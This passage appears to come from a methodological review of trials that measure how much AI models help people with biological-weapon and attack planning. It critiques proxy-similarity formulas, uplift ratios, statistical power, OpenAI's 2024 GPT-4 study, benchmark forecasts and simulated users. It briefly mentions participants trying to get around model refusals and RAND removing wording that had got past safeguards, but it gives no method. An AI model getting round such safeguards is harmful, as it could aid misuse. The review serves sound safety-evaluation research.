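In the appendix to their position paper, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to calculate how well a proxy represents a dangerous task. They describe every task by 18 features, each scored from 0 to 1 in their example:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Thinking | Complexity, expertise, type of reasoning, time horizon |
| Knowledge | Programming, chemistry, biology, physics, social engineering, materials |
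| Resources | Tools, breadth of information, coordination, materials |
| Risk | Detectability, reversibility, potential scale, immediacy |

They then calculate the similarity S between two tasks:

S = Σ wₖaₖbₖ ÷ (|Σ wₖaₖ| × |Σ wₖbₖ|)

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two tasks' scores on feature k, and wₖ is the weight that experts give that feature. A second formula, a logistic curve, converts similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid:

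P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

In the worked example, the proxy task is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is planning how to acquire biological materials that could be misused. Vaccaro and colleagues give the similarity between the two tasks as 0.78. With β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59, the exponent is −0.75 − 1.59 × 0.78 = −1.99, and the probability is 0.88.

The similarity formula has a basic fault. A task should have a similarity of 1 with itself, and under this formula it usually doesn't. If all 18 weights are 1/18, the proxy in the example has a similarity of 1.22 with itself and 1.08 with the target. If all the weights are 1, the figures are 0.07 and 0.06. Doubling every weight doubles the top of the fraction and quadruples the bottom, so the similarity halves even though the features' relative importance hasn't changed. The paper doesn't give the weights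 behind the 0.78, so nobody can check it.

A standard measure called weighted cosine similarity would solve this:

S = Σ wₖaₖbₖ ÷ √(Σ wₖaₖ² × Σ wₖbₖ²)

Every task then has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the overall size of the weights doesn't matter. With equal weights, the example gives 0.90. But this measure doesn't account for how high the scores are overall. A task that scores half as high as another on every feature would have a similarity of 1 with it, although it might be far easier.

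Under the corrected formula, the two tasks have a similarity of 0.99 on the first 14 features but only 0.65 on the four risk features, because researchers choose less dangerous tasks as proxies. Including the risk features therefore penalizes a proxy for being safe enough to use. That is reasonable only if those features also change how much AI helps, for instance because an attacker has to work in secret.

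Vaccaro and colleagues assumed the two coefficients in the logistic step for illustration, as they did the feature scores. With those coefficients, almost any proxy would look acceptable, because the estimated chance of being valid is 68% for a proxy that has nothing in common with its target and only 91% for a perfect match.

The paper is also unclear about what makes a proxy "valid". In the main text, the proxy must have an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that it explains over a quarter of the variation in results it hasn't been fitted to. In the appendix, it must have a correlation of at least 0.25. In a simple linear relationship, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation, and explaining 25% requires a correlation of 0.5.

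Even with a perfect correlation, a proxy could misstate the uplift on the real task. If three models had uplift ratios of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the proxy and 2, 4 and 6 on the real task, the correlation would be 1, but the proxy would badly understate the danger. The appendix also calculates one correlation across many pairs of tasks, whereas the logistic curve is supposed to predict whether a particular pair reaches the threshold. Testing a pair of tasks once gives a single point, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation, so researchers would need results for that pair from several models or groups of users.

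The biggest difficulty is that validating a proxy requires results from the target task, and researchers need a proxy mainly because they cannot safely run that task. The worked example avoids this problem only because its target is itself a written plan. Testing it would show whether one paper exercise predicts another, but not how well a written plan predicts success in a real attack.

Vaccaro and colleagues present the calculation as an example and say that the features, weights and other details still need testing. The figure of 0.88 is no reason to trust any particular proxy, but the list of features is useful because researchers who use it have to state how their proxy differs from the real task.

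### Checks that remain possible

As a first step, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether results from one safe task carry over to another. If AI's effect on growing one type of cell predicts its effect on growing another but not on producing a harmless virus, a cell-culture trial shouldn't be used to support claims about virus production. Researchers would still have to assume that the results extend to a dangerous task, but they would know how quickly predictions get worse as tasks become less alike.

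Evaluators could test expert grading on a harmless laboratory project. Participants would write plans for the project, experts would grade them, and technicians would follow them exactly. If plans that scored 5 worked no more often than plans that scored 3, expert scores for attack plans would deserve little weight.

A simpler check is whether people with relevant expertise do better on the proxy. RAND's results are mixed. The two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models came last and third from last, as one would hope. But the team that came first had no background in biology or operations, so the scores may have depended more on careful reading than on prior expertise. Real planning may depend on careful reading in the same way, or this may be true only of written exercises.

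Experts can also compare a proxy with the real task step by step, without anyone attempting the real task. This can reveal a step that the proxy leaves out, but it can't show how much AI would help with that step.

### Protecting participants and the public

Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people, mainly protect participants. A board approved Active Site's trial and every later change to it. Participants were adults who gave written consent, and they could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. They also had to complete biosafety training, and the team excluded anyone who refused to follow the safety rules.

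Danger to the public should be assessed separately. Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing the study and authorised its release. Two funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or implementation, but a board without funders would be better placed to decide impartially whether to publish.

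Participants may learn something dangerous, so researchers have to consider whom they admit. Active Site's published entry criteria cover age, availability, English, laboratory experience and willingness to follow the rules, but not participants' intentions. That seems proportionate for skills that universities teach to thousands of students, but more screening makes sense for attack planning. Some organisations use their own employees or people with security clearances. This makes a trial safer but also makes its participants less realistic. Practitioners warned the STREAM team that such people may know more than many attackers do.

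Giving participants feedback may be riskier than the task itself. A novice who writes an attack plan doesn't know which parts would work, but could learn this from an expert's corrections. Researchers can grade the plans without showing participants the grades, and explain this before they agree to take part. Researchers also have to store the plans securely. RAND kept all its research activity on a protected network.

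Publication raises the same problem on a larger scale. A detailed marking scheme for an attack plan is also a checklist for an attacker, but if researchers keep it secret, outsiders can't check whether it rewards the right things. RAND published excerpts from its chat logs after removing the wording that had got past the safeguards, and it didn't name the two models. Walsh points out that without the names, other researchers can't compare the results with those for different models. Naming the models would have revealed which public product was more willing to discuss an attack, though this matters less once a company has withdrawn the model.

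STREAM recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that such institutes also keep a secure register of study plans, so that auditors can check whether researchers changed their methods after seeing the results.

Someone also has to decide what counts as sensitive, and a company may be tempted to label embarrassing findings sensitive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a committee for each decision, made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. The committee would disclose that it had withheld something and give the basic reason. Where the knowledge is proprietary, companies could replace the outside expert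 with their own safety team, although more serious claims would still require a named external reviewer. This exception weakens the proposal in the cases where a conflict of interest is most likely.

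## Calculating uplift and reading small or null effects

After grading, researchers estimate uplift from the participants' scores. They can report the same result in several ways, and some make it sound much bigger than others. They also have to decide what they can conclude from a small difference or no difference, which depends largely on how many people took part.

### One result stated five ways

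Suppose that 10 of 100 people complete a task without AI, 30 of 100 complete it with AI, and the AI alone succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts. Let H be the success rate of people alone, A that of the AI alone, and B that of people with AI:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio, U | B ÷ H | 3 |
| Synergy ratio, S | B ÷ the larger of H and A | 0.75 |
| Difference | B − H | 20 percentage points |
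| Risk ratio | B ÷ H, for success rates only | 3 |
| Odds ratio | [B ÷ (1 − B)] ÷ [H ÷ (1 − H)] | 3.86 |

U equals the risk ratio here because the scores are success rates. U can also be a ratio of average marks or working speeds. Vaccaro and colleagues propose U as the main measure of uplift partly because it has no units, which they think allows comparisons between very different tasks.

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Papers often report odds ratios because common statistical models for yes-or-no results produce them. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. A rise from 1% to 3% has an odds ratio of 3.06. A rise from 30% to 90% also triples the success rate, but its odds ratio is 21. The absolute difference in success rates matters too, since over 1,000 attempts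 the first rise would add 20 successes and the second 600.

Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 for a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%, which is roughly a 3.4-fold increase. With unaided accuracy fixed at 5%, the odds ratio's confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to increases of about 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold. The effect is still large, but comparing 4.16 with another study's risk ratio would mean comparing different quantities.

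### Where the uplift ratio misleads

U changes if the marking scheme gives everyone some marks automatically. Suppose people average 2 marks without AI and 6 with it, so U is 3. If everyone also gets 2 marks for handing in a plan, the averages become 4 and 8 and U falls to 2, although nobody's plan has changed. The difference is 4 marks either way. RAND's study of attack plans had a mild version of this problem because its scale started at 1. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, so U was 0.94. Subtracting the automatic mark from both averages makes it 0.91.

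Ratios are comparable between studies only if a score of zero means the same thing in each. Even results for one model can differ a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of past studies lists ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two Anthropic trials on acquiring biological weapons. Only the higher ratio was statistically significant. The table doesn't give the number of participants in either trial, so chance may explain much of the gap.

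U also can't exceed 1 ÷ H, because success rates can't exceed 100%. If more than 20% of people succeed unaided, U can't reach 5, the level that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern. In Active Site's trial, 55.3% of the internet group managed cell culture, so even an AI that made everyone succeed would have produced a ratio of only 1.8. A company that watched only for a ratio of 5 would miss an AI that removed this obstacle completely.

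If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that requires the highest level of scrutiny, because the AI has apparently made an impossible task possible. But in a small trial, zero successes may be due to chance. Their table includes an Anthropic study with eight people per group. If 10% of people could do a task unaided, a group of eight would contain no successes 43% of the time. After seeing zero successes out of eight, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 31%. With zero out of 76, they could say it is below 4%.

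In the extreme case, one of the eight people in the AI group succeeds and nobody in the control group does. U is infinite, but if AI made no difference, that one success was equally likely to occur in either group. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the number of successes in each group, along with the difference and the ratio, each with a confidence interval.

### What 76 people per group can detect

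Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. For two success rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here zα depends on how strict the significance test is, and zβ on the desired power. zα is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which checks only for improvement, and zβ is 0.84 for 80% power.

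Active Site's trial had 76 people in its internet group, of whom 6.6% completed the core tasks, and 77 in its AI group. If AI raised success from 6.6% to 20%, the formula gives

n = 2.49² × (0.062 + 0.160) ÷ 0.134² ≈ 76

So a trial of this size could detect a tripling fairly reliably, but not much less.

The formula is only approximate when successes are this rare. Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, instead calculates how likely each possible split of the successes between the groups would be if AI had no effect. With five successes in the control group, an AI group of the same size would need at least 13 to reach significance. Allowing for chance variation in both groups gives these results for 76 people in each:

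| True success rate with AI | Increase from 6.6% | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2 times | 28% |
| 20% | 3 times | 73% |
| 22% | 3.3 times | 82% |
| 33% | 5 times | About 99% |

Hong and colleagues estimate somewhat higher power after the fact, at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 3 corresponds to a success rate of about 17%, for which the exact test has a power of only about 57%. By either calculation, the trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably. That would have required about 250 people per group, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

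This is why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect". If AI doubled success, a trial of this size would still give a non-significant result 72% of the time. If AI did nothing, the exact test would give one about 97% of the time. A non-significant result alone is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling, so it is very weak evidence against a doubling. It is about 3.5 times as likely with no effect as with a tripling, so it is moderate evidence against an effect that large.

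The full results are more informative than whether the difference was significant. Four successes with AI against five without is more reassuring than eleven against four would have been, although neither difference is significant. The confidence interval for the risk ratio takes these counts into account, and it still includes a doubling of the success rate with AI.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

Low power and a strict threshold caused a public argument about one of the first large uplift studies. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

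Each participant answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The questions concerned different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. Participants had five hours, and the median person finished in about three. Gryphon Scientific graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how difficult they found each question.

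With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. There was no sign that GPT-4 saved time. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. The experts' larger gain may therefore reflect a more helpful model rather than their expertise. The gain in completeness may be partly superficial, since people often don't write down every detail they find, while a chatbot produces long answers by default.

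None of these gains was significant by the threshold OpenAI chose. OpenAI ran separate tests for each measure, question and group, then applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. It does this because running more tests makes a false positive more likely. If AI had no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one "significant" result 40% of the time, and 50 tests would do so 92% of the time. Five measures, five questions and two groups make 50 combinations, so if the correction covered all of them, each result needed a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05.

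According to a footnote, total accuracy would have shown a significant difference if tested alone and without the correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have run that test. In his view, the correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis, but this study had an obvious one, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had made a worrying result look reassuring, probably by accident.

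Marcus is right that one main question needs only one test. Total accuracy is also more sensitive than accuracy on any single question, because averaging removes some noise. If scores on the five questions have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, their average varies between people by about a third less than a single score does. But OpenAI listed five measures without making one of them the main outcome. Picking total accuracy after seeing that it gives a significant result is the kind of choice the correction guards against. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as the main outcome before the study began, a single test without the correction would have been justified.

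Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five questions, which would happen by luck only once in 32 times if each question were a separate coin toss. But the same 50 experts answered every question, so one unusually able group could have come out ahead on all of them. He also points out that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 on one question, compared with one of 25 without it. This is a fourfold difference, but luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

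OpenAI was more cautious than much of the coverage. It wrote that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and warned that statistical methods designed to avoid false alarms are poorly suited to detecting danger. But in its summary it wrote that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". That claim requires an upper limit for the effect, which a non-significant result alone can't establish. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the same chance requires a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Walsh points out that the same gains could have been significant with many more participants.

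### Showing that an effect is small

Researchers who want to claim that a model adds little can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider unimportant. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is below the upper margin and one for whether it is above the lower margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this for non-significant uplift results. For misuse, the upper margin is the important one, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a safety problem.

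Researchers could describe the same trial as showing "no meaningful uplift" or as inconclusive, depending on the margin they choose. Active Site's result passes with a margin of 10 percentage points, because the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. It fails with a margin of a twofold increase, because even the 90% interval for the ratio extends slightly above 2. It would pass comfortably with a margin of a fivefold increase. If researchers choose the margin after seeing the data, they can nearly always find one that gives the answer they want.

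*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. An uplift study could likewise state the largest effect it hasn't ruled out, and policymakers could then decide whether an effect of that size would be acceptable. The paper also warns that with over 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant.

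An equivalence test can also fail because the study is too small. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes a comparison of two machine-learning methods with two runs each. The observed difference of 0.0056 was within the 0.01 margin, but the test couldn't establish equivalence. With so few runs, it would nearly always have failed, even if the methods were identical. According to the paper, 80% power would require 12 runs per method if there were no true difference, and about 42 if the true difference equalled the observed one.

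Uplift trials need many participants to rule out substantial uplift when success is rare. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, researchers would need nearly 400 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that AI doesn't double the success rate. That is more than they would need to detect a real doubling. A company's trial of 20 or 30 people is too small to provide this reassurance, however encouraging the results look.

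### Pooling tasks and missing rare users

Combining several tasks is cheaper than recruiting hundreds more people. Hong and colleagues did this in the analysis that estimated a 1.42-fold increase for a typical task. They used partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate towards the average of all the tasks and moves uncertain estimates furthest. In a simple version,

pooled estimate = w × (task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average over tasks)

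where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). The effect's true spread between tasks is τ, and σ is the uncertainty of the estimate for this task. Suppose that AI helps by 5 points on average, with a spread of 5, and that one task shows a gain of 20 points. If the uncertainty is 10 points, w is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 8 points. If the uncertainty is only 2.5 points, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 17.

Pooling results across tasks is sensible if the tasks are similar enough for each to provide information about the others. If one task is very different, pooling can hide the difference. An AI that helps a great deal with planning and not at all with four manual tasks may appear to help slightly with everything. Hong and colleagues tried several versions of their statistical model and got similar overall estimates, but the estimates for individual tasks varied between versions. The overall estimate is therefore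 more trustworthy than the estimate for any one task.

Averages over people can hide danger in the same way. Suppose AI does nothing for 95 people out of 100 but raises the other five from 4 marks to 8, enough to make their plans workable. The average rises by only 0.2 marks, which researchers might easily miss or dismiss as unimportant. Marcus raises this concern about OpenAI's study, since a single malicious expert who succeeds could be enough to cause a disaster.

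A small trial may not include any of the few people who can get exceptional help from a model. If 2% of users can, a group of 25 has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a group of 76 has a 22% chance. Researchers should therefore publish the whole range of scores and look closely at the best performers, as well as comparing averages. OpenAI did some of this by counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, although the numbers were small.

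Testing whether an effect differs between groups is even harder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that it takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. Active Site's team checked whether AI's benefit in cell culture depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of AI, and found no significant evidence that it did. But with 153 people, the team could have missed all but the largest differences.

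### Three positions on statistical evidence

Researchers disagree about how strict uplift studies should be. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, a significance threshold of 0.05, and lenient corrections for multiple tests. Researchers should publish both the raw and the corrected P values so that a strict correction can't conceal a real risk.

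This fits the purpose of misuse testing, but a fivefold increase is a strange example of the smallest worrying effect. In Zhang and colleagues' own table, Anthropic's two significant results for weapons planning are ratios of 2.1 and 2.5. The second was for Claude Opus 4, and they say Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to give that model stronger protections. A trial designed only to detect a fivefold increase could easily have missed an effect that Anthropic took seriously.

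*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, arguing that the field is young, researchers have many choices in how they analyse their data, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. The guidelines would relax the threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of a simple pass or fail, so a result with a p-value of 0.03 would still count as some evidence.

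These two positions seem far apart, but they require almost the same number of people. The figures below are approximate, start from 6.6% unaided success, and use two-sided tests, which need more people than the one-sided test above:

| Standard | People per group to detect a doubling | A tripling | A fivefold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.05, power 80% (common practice) | 320 | 100 | 32 |
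| Threshold 0.05, power 95% (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 530 | 165 | 53 |
| Threshold 0.005, power 80% (the guidelines' threshold) | 540 | 170 | 54 |
| Threshold 0.005, power 95% (both) | 800 | 250 | 81 |

The median study discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, or about 55 per group if split evenly. With unaided success this low, that is just enough to detect a fivefold increase by either standard and far too few to detect a doubling. The main disagreement is about how to treat borderline results. With a threshold of 0.005, most of them would not count as established effects, and developers would have an excuse to ignore them.

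Romero-Severson would give up formal hypothesis tests for this kind of study. This view came out of the pilot at Los Alamos, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Everyone had two attempts at the three-day task, and an expert briefly helped people who were stuck.

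The pilot's uplift ratio depends heavily on what counts as success. On the first attempt, three people finished with AI and one finished without it, a ratio of 3. After both attempts, four had finished with AI and three without it, a ratio of 1.3. Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin for three people with AI and two without it, a ratio of 1.5. Even the largest of these gaps would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI had no effect.

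Romero-Severson argues that people and settings vary too much for a single yes-or-no test to be useful, and that researchers should record in detail where and why participants go wrong. In preliminary sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its replies were so long that they slowed people down. Unlike a P value, these observations suggest where a better model would help.

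But they can't show how often AI makes the difference between failure and success, and someone still has to decide whether to release a model. Romero-Severson also suggests a rule of thumb for sample size: divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the AI group should have about 100 people. But this rule doesn't account for how often AI lets someone succeed. If AI made the difference for 1% of users, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, it would need about 300 people.

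The three approaches suit different claims. A strict threshold makes sense for a paper announcing that AI has a new effect on people, and detailed observation is best for learning how the effect comes about. For a decision about precautions, Vaccaro and colleagues are right that the cost of each mistake should matter, but a significance threshold is a clumsy way to include it. A more direct rule is to take precautions when

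p × (cost of missing the danger) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the probability that the uplift is large enough to matter. If missing the danger would be 20 times as costly as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile once p exceeds about 5%. If it would be five times as costly, p has to exceed about 17%. From the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues, the probability that AI more than doubled success on a typical laboratory task was roughly 13%, assuming a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale. Someone who considered a doubling dangerous would therefore take precautions in the first case but not in the second, even though the trial's main result was nowhere near significant.

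## Estimating results for new models without a new trial

Reliable uplift trials can need hundreds of people, and AI companies release models faster than researchers can test them this way. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, says that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial like this could not finish in time.

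Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than the cost. He estimates that two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but he points out that much of a benchmark's value may come from showing that models do worse than experts, and most benchmarks seem to stop being useful for that within months.

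He also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is easy once they have signed up. That is true if the whole AI group can use the new model, as at Active Site, but then nobody can tell how much each model contributed. Estimating each model's effect requires a separate group of people for each model, and Active Site needed about 75 people per group to detect even a large effect.

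### Regular trials that check benchmarks

Righetti proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, independent of any company's release schedule. Companies would still test every model with benchmarks, and the trials would show how well the benchmark results predict what people can do with AI.

Righetti's proposal applies only where companies can meaningfully reverse a release decision. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so a trial that finds a problem after release comes too late. Righetti also excludes cases where the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long.

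For hacking, a trial's results may already be out of date after six months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports how the UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of tasks that models can complete alone with 80% reliability. The institute measures length by the time human experts need for the task. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it had estimated in November 2025. At the faster rate, models could handle tasks 2.4 times as long after six months and nearly six times as long after a year. Laboratory skills may not improve at the same rate, but a trial that takes a year to prepare and run could be badly out of date when its results appear.

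Righetti suggests that a continuous trial could recruit new people as models come out, if policymakers ever need constant evidence. This would avoid repeated set-up but wouldn't give precise results for each model. If the trial added ten people a month to each group, it would take over seven months to match the size of Active Site's groups.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to forecast the uplift from new models. Researchers would collect the uplift ratios from those trials and the benchmark scores of the models involved, then fit an equation of the form

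U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much U changes when that score rises by one point. For a new model, researchers would only have to run the benchmarks, keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast uplift passes a preset limit. For biology, the benchmarks might be graduate-level exams and tests of how reliably a model follows instructions. For hacking, they might be tests of general coding and of writing exploits.

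The equation needs a constant term. Without one, a model that scored zero on every benchmark would have a forecast uplift ratio of 0, meaning that people using it would achieve nothing. A useless model should leave the ratio close to 1. The constant is easy to add, but researchers then have one more number to estimate from very few trials. Three invented trials show how serious this problem is:

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Uplift ratio |
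|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Third | 40% | 60% | 2.0 |
| New | 60% | 70% | Unknown |

The equation U = 0.6 − 0.01A + 0.03B fits all three trials perfectly and forecasts a ratio of 2.1 for the new model. If the second trial had found 1.6 instead of 1.8, which could easily happen by chance, the perfect fit would be U = 0.6 + 0.05A − 0.01B, and the forecast would be 2.9. Benchmark A would then seem to cause all of the uplift instead of reducing it. In both cases, the perfect fit is no evidence that the equation is right, because an equation with three adjustable numbers can nearly always match three results exactly. With more benchmarks than trials, infinitely many equations would fit perfectly.

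Using only benchmark A makes the forecast steadier, at 2.75 with the original result and 2.68 with the changed one. But the standard 95% prediction interval for the 2.75 forecast runs from below zero to about 6.5, which excludes almost no plausible results.

The real data aren't much better. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies has nine entries, four of which give no uplift ratio. The other five give nine ratios for four tasks. The largest set, on plans for acquiring biological weapons, has four ratios for three models. Two of those ratios, 2.1 and 1.5, are for the same model, so an equation based on benchmark scores would have to forecast the same uplift for both.

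More trials would help, but other problems would remain. Righetti notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across subjects. If models that improve at biology also improve at coding, it's hard to tell which improvement raised the uplift. New models also tend to score higher than any model in the past trials, so researchers have to assume that the relationship between scores and uplift continues beyond their data. And many of the tasks that Ellison and colleagues studied no longer distinguish between models, so scores on them would barely change even if uplift rose sharply.

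A large set of conversations gives some idea of how well such forecasts could work. Chang and colleagues used the scores of people alone and AI alone to predict how often people with AI would get each question right. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.55 when people tried a question themselves before using the AI and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI, so the predictions explained only about 30% to 40% of the variation between questions. How much the AI improved people's answers is closer to what an uplift forecast needs to predict, and the AI's own score explained just 7% of the variation in that improvement.

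The relation between benchmarks and uplift also depends on how people use the model. In the same study, for each point by which GPT-4o outscored Llama when both worked alone, GPT-4o's users outscored Llama's by 0.36 points if they went straight to the AI, but by only 0.2 points if they tried the question first. An equation fitted to data from beginners using chatbots in 2025 could easily be wrong for people with another year of practice, or for people who let an agent do the work.

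Vaccaro and colleagues call the equation an initial step and also recommend studying why AI helps people, such as by supplying missing information or speeding up work they could already do. Knowing why could show when an old forecast has stopped applying. If a model helps mainly by supplying facts, its uplift should level off once it can supply all the relevant ones, even if its other scores keep rising. In the meantime, a forecast is more useful for deciding which model to test next than for declaring one safe. Researchers should run a trial whenever the upper end of the forecast's interval passes the limit, even if the forecast itself doesn't.

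### Letting a second model play the user

Researchers can also replace the participants with a second language model, called a simulated user. They give it a goal and often a description of the person it should imitate. It messages the model under test and responds to each reply until it has an answer or reaches a limit on turns. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared six models in this role and chose Claude Sonnet 5. They used the same simulated user and instructions for every model they tested, so differences in the results wouldn't come from changing the user.

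A consistent simulated user may still be unrealistic. Chang and colleagues could check this because they had real conversations about the same questions. They gave GPT-4o a question and asked it to write what a person would type, then either to continue the conversation or to choose an answer. They also trained a second version on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. On questions left out of the training, these were the correlations with real users' accuracy:

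| Method of prediction | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without the extra training, the simulated user gave worse predictions than using no user at all. It failed to reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training improved the predictions, but they were still off by an average of 15 to 17 percentage points per question. The training conversations used the same two AI models as the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained simulated user can predict results for a new model.

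Real conversations show which mistakes a simulated user has to imitate. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly all 50 times by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out information that the model needed. A language model simulating the user is unlikely to make these mistakes if its instructions contain the whole question.

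Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found similar differences in customer service. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers tended to be too helpful. They often gave all the relevant details at once and complained less than people did when the agent made a mistake. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one model about these differences and asked it to behave more like a person, some of its habits improved but its overall realism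 score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated users can also make an AI look worse than it does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same kind of retail task. Simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. If misuse tests show the same pattern, simulated users could make a model look less dangerous than it is on the hardest tasks, and researchers couldn't correct this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

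Simulated users can also be biased towards a particular AI. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tested the effect of this by deliberately making simulated users give more favourable feedback to a chosen agent. The agents' scores and rankings changed, but none of the three sets of quality checks it studied detected the bias. Using the same simulated user for every model doesn't prevent this bias, so a company shouldn't rely on one of its own models to play the user when it compares its products with others.

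Some researchers are using recorded conversations to try to make simulated users more realistic. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares simulated users with real people in 483 customer-service conversations and in larger collections on mathematics, writing and general questions. Misuse researchers have far less data of this kind. Active Site's transcripts are probably the closest equivalent for laboratory work, but they come from only 77 people using models from 2025.

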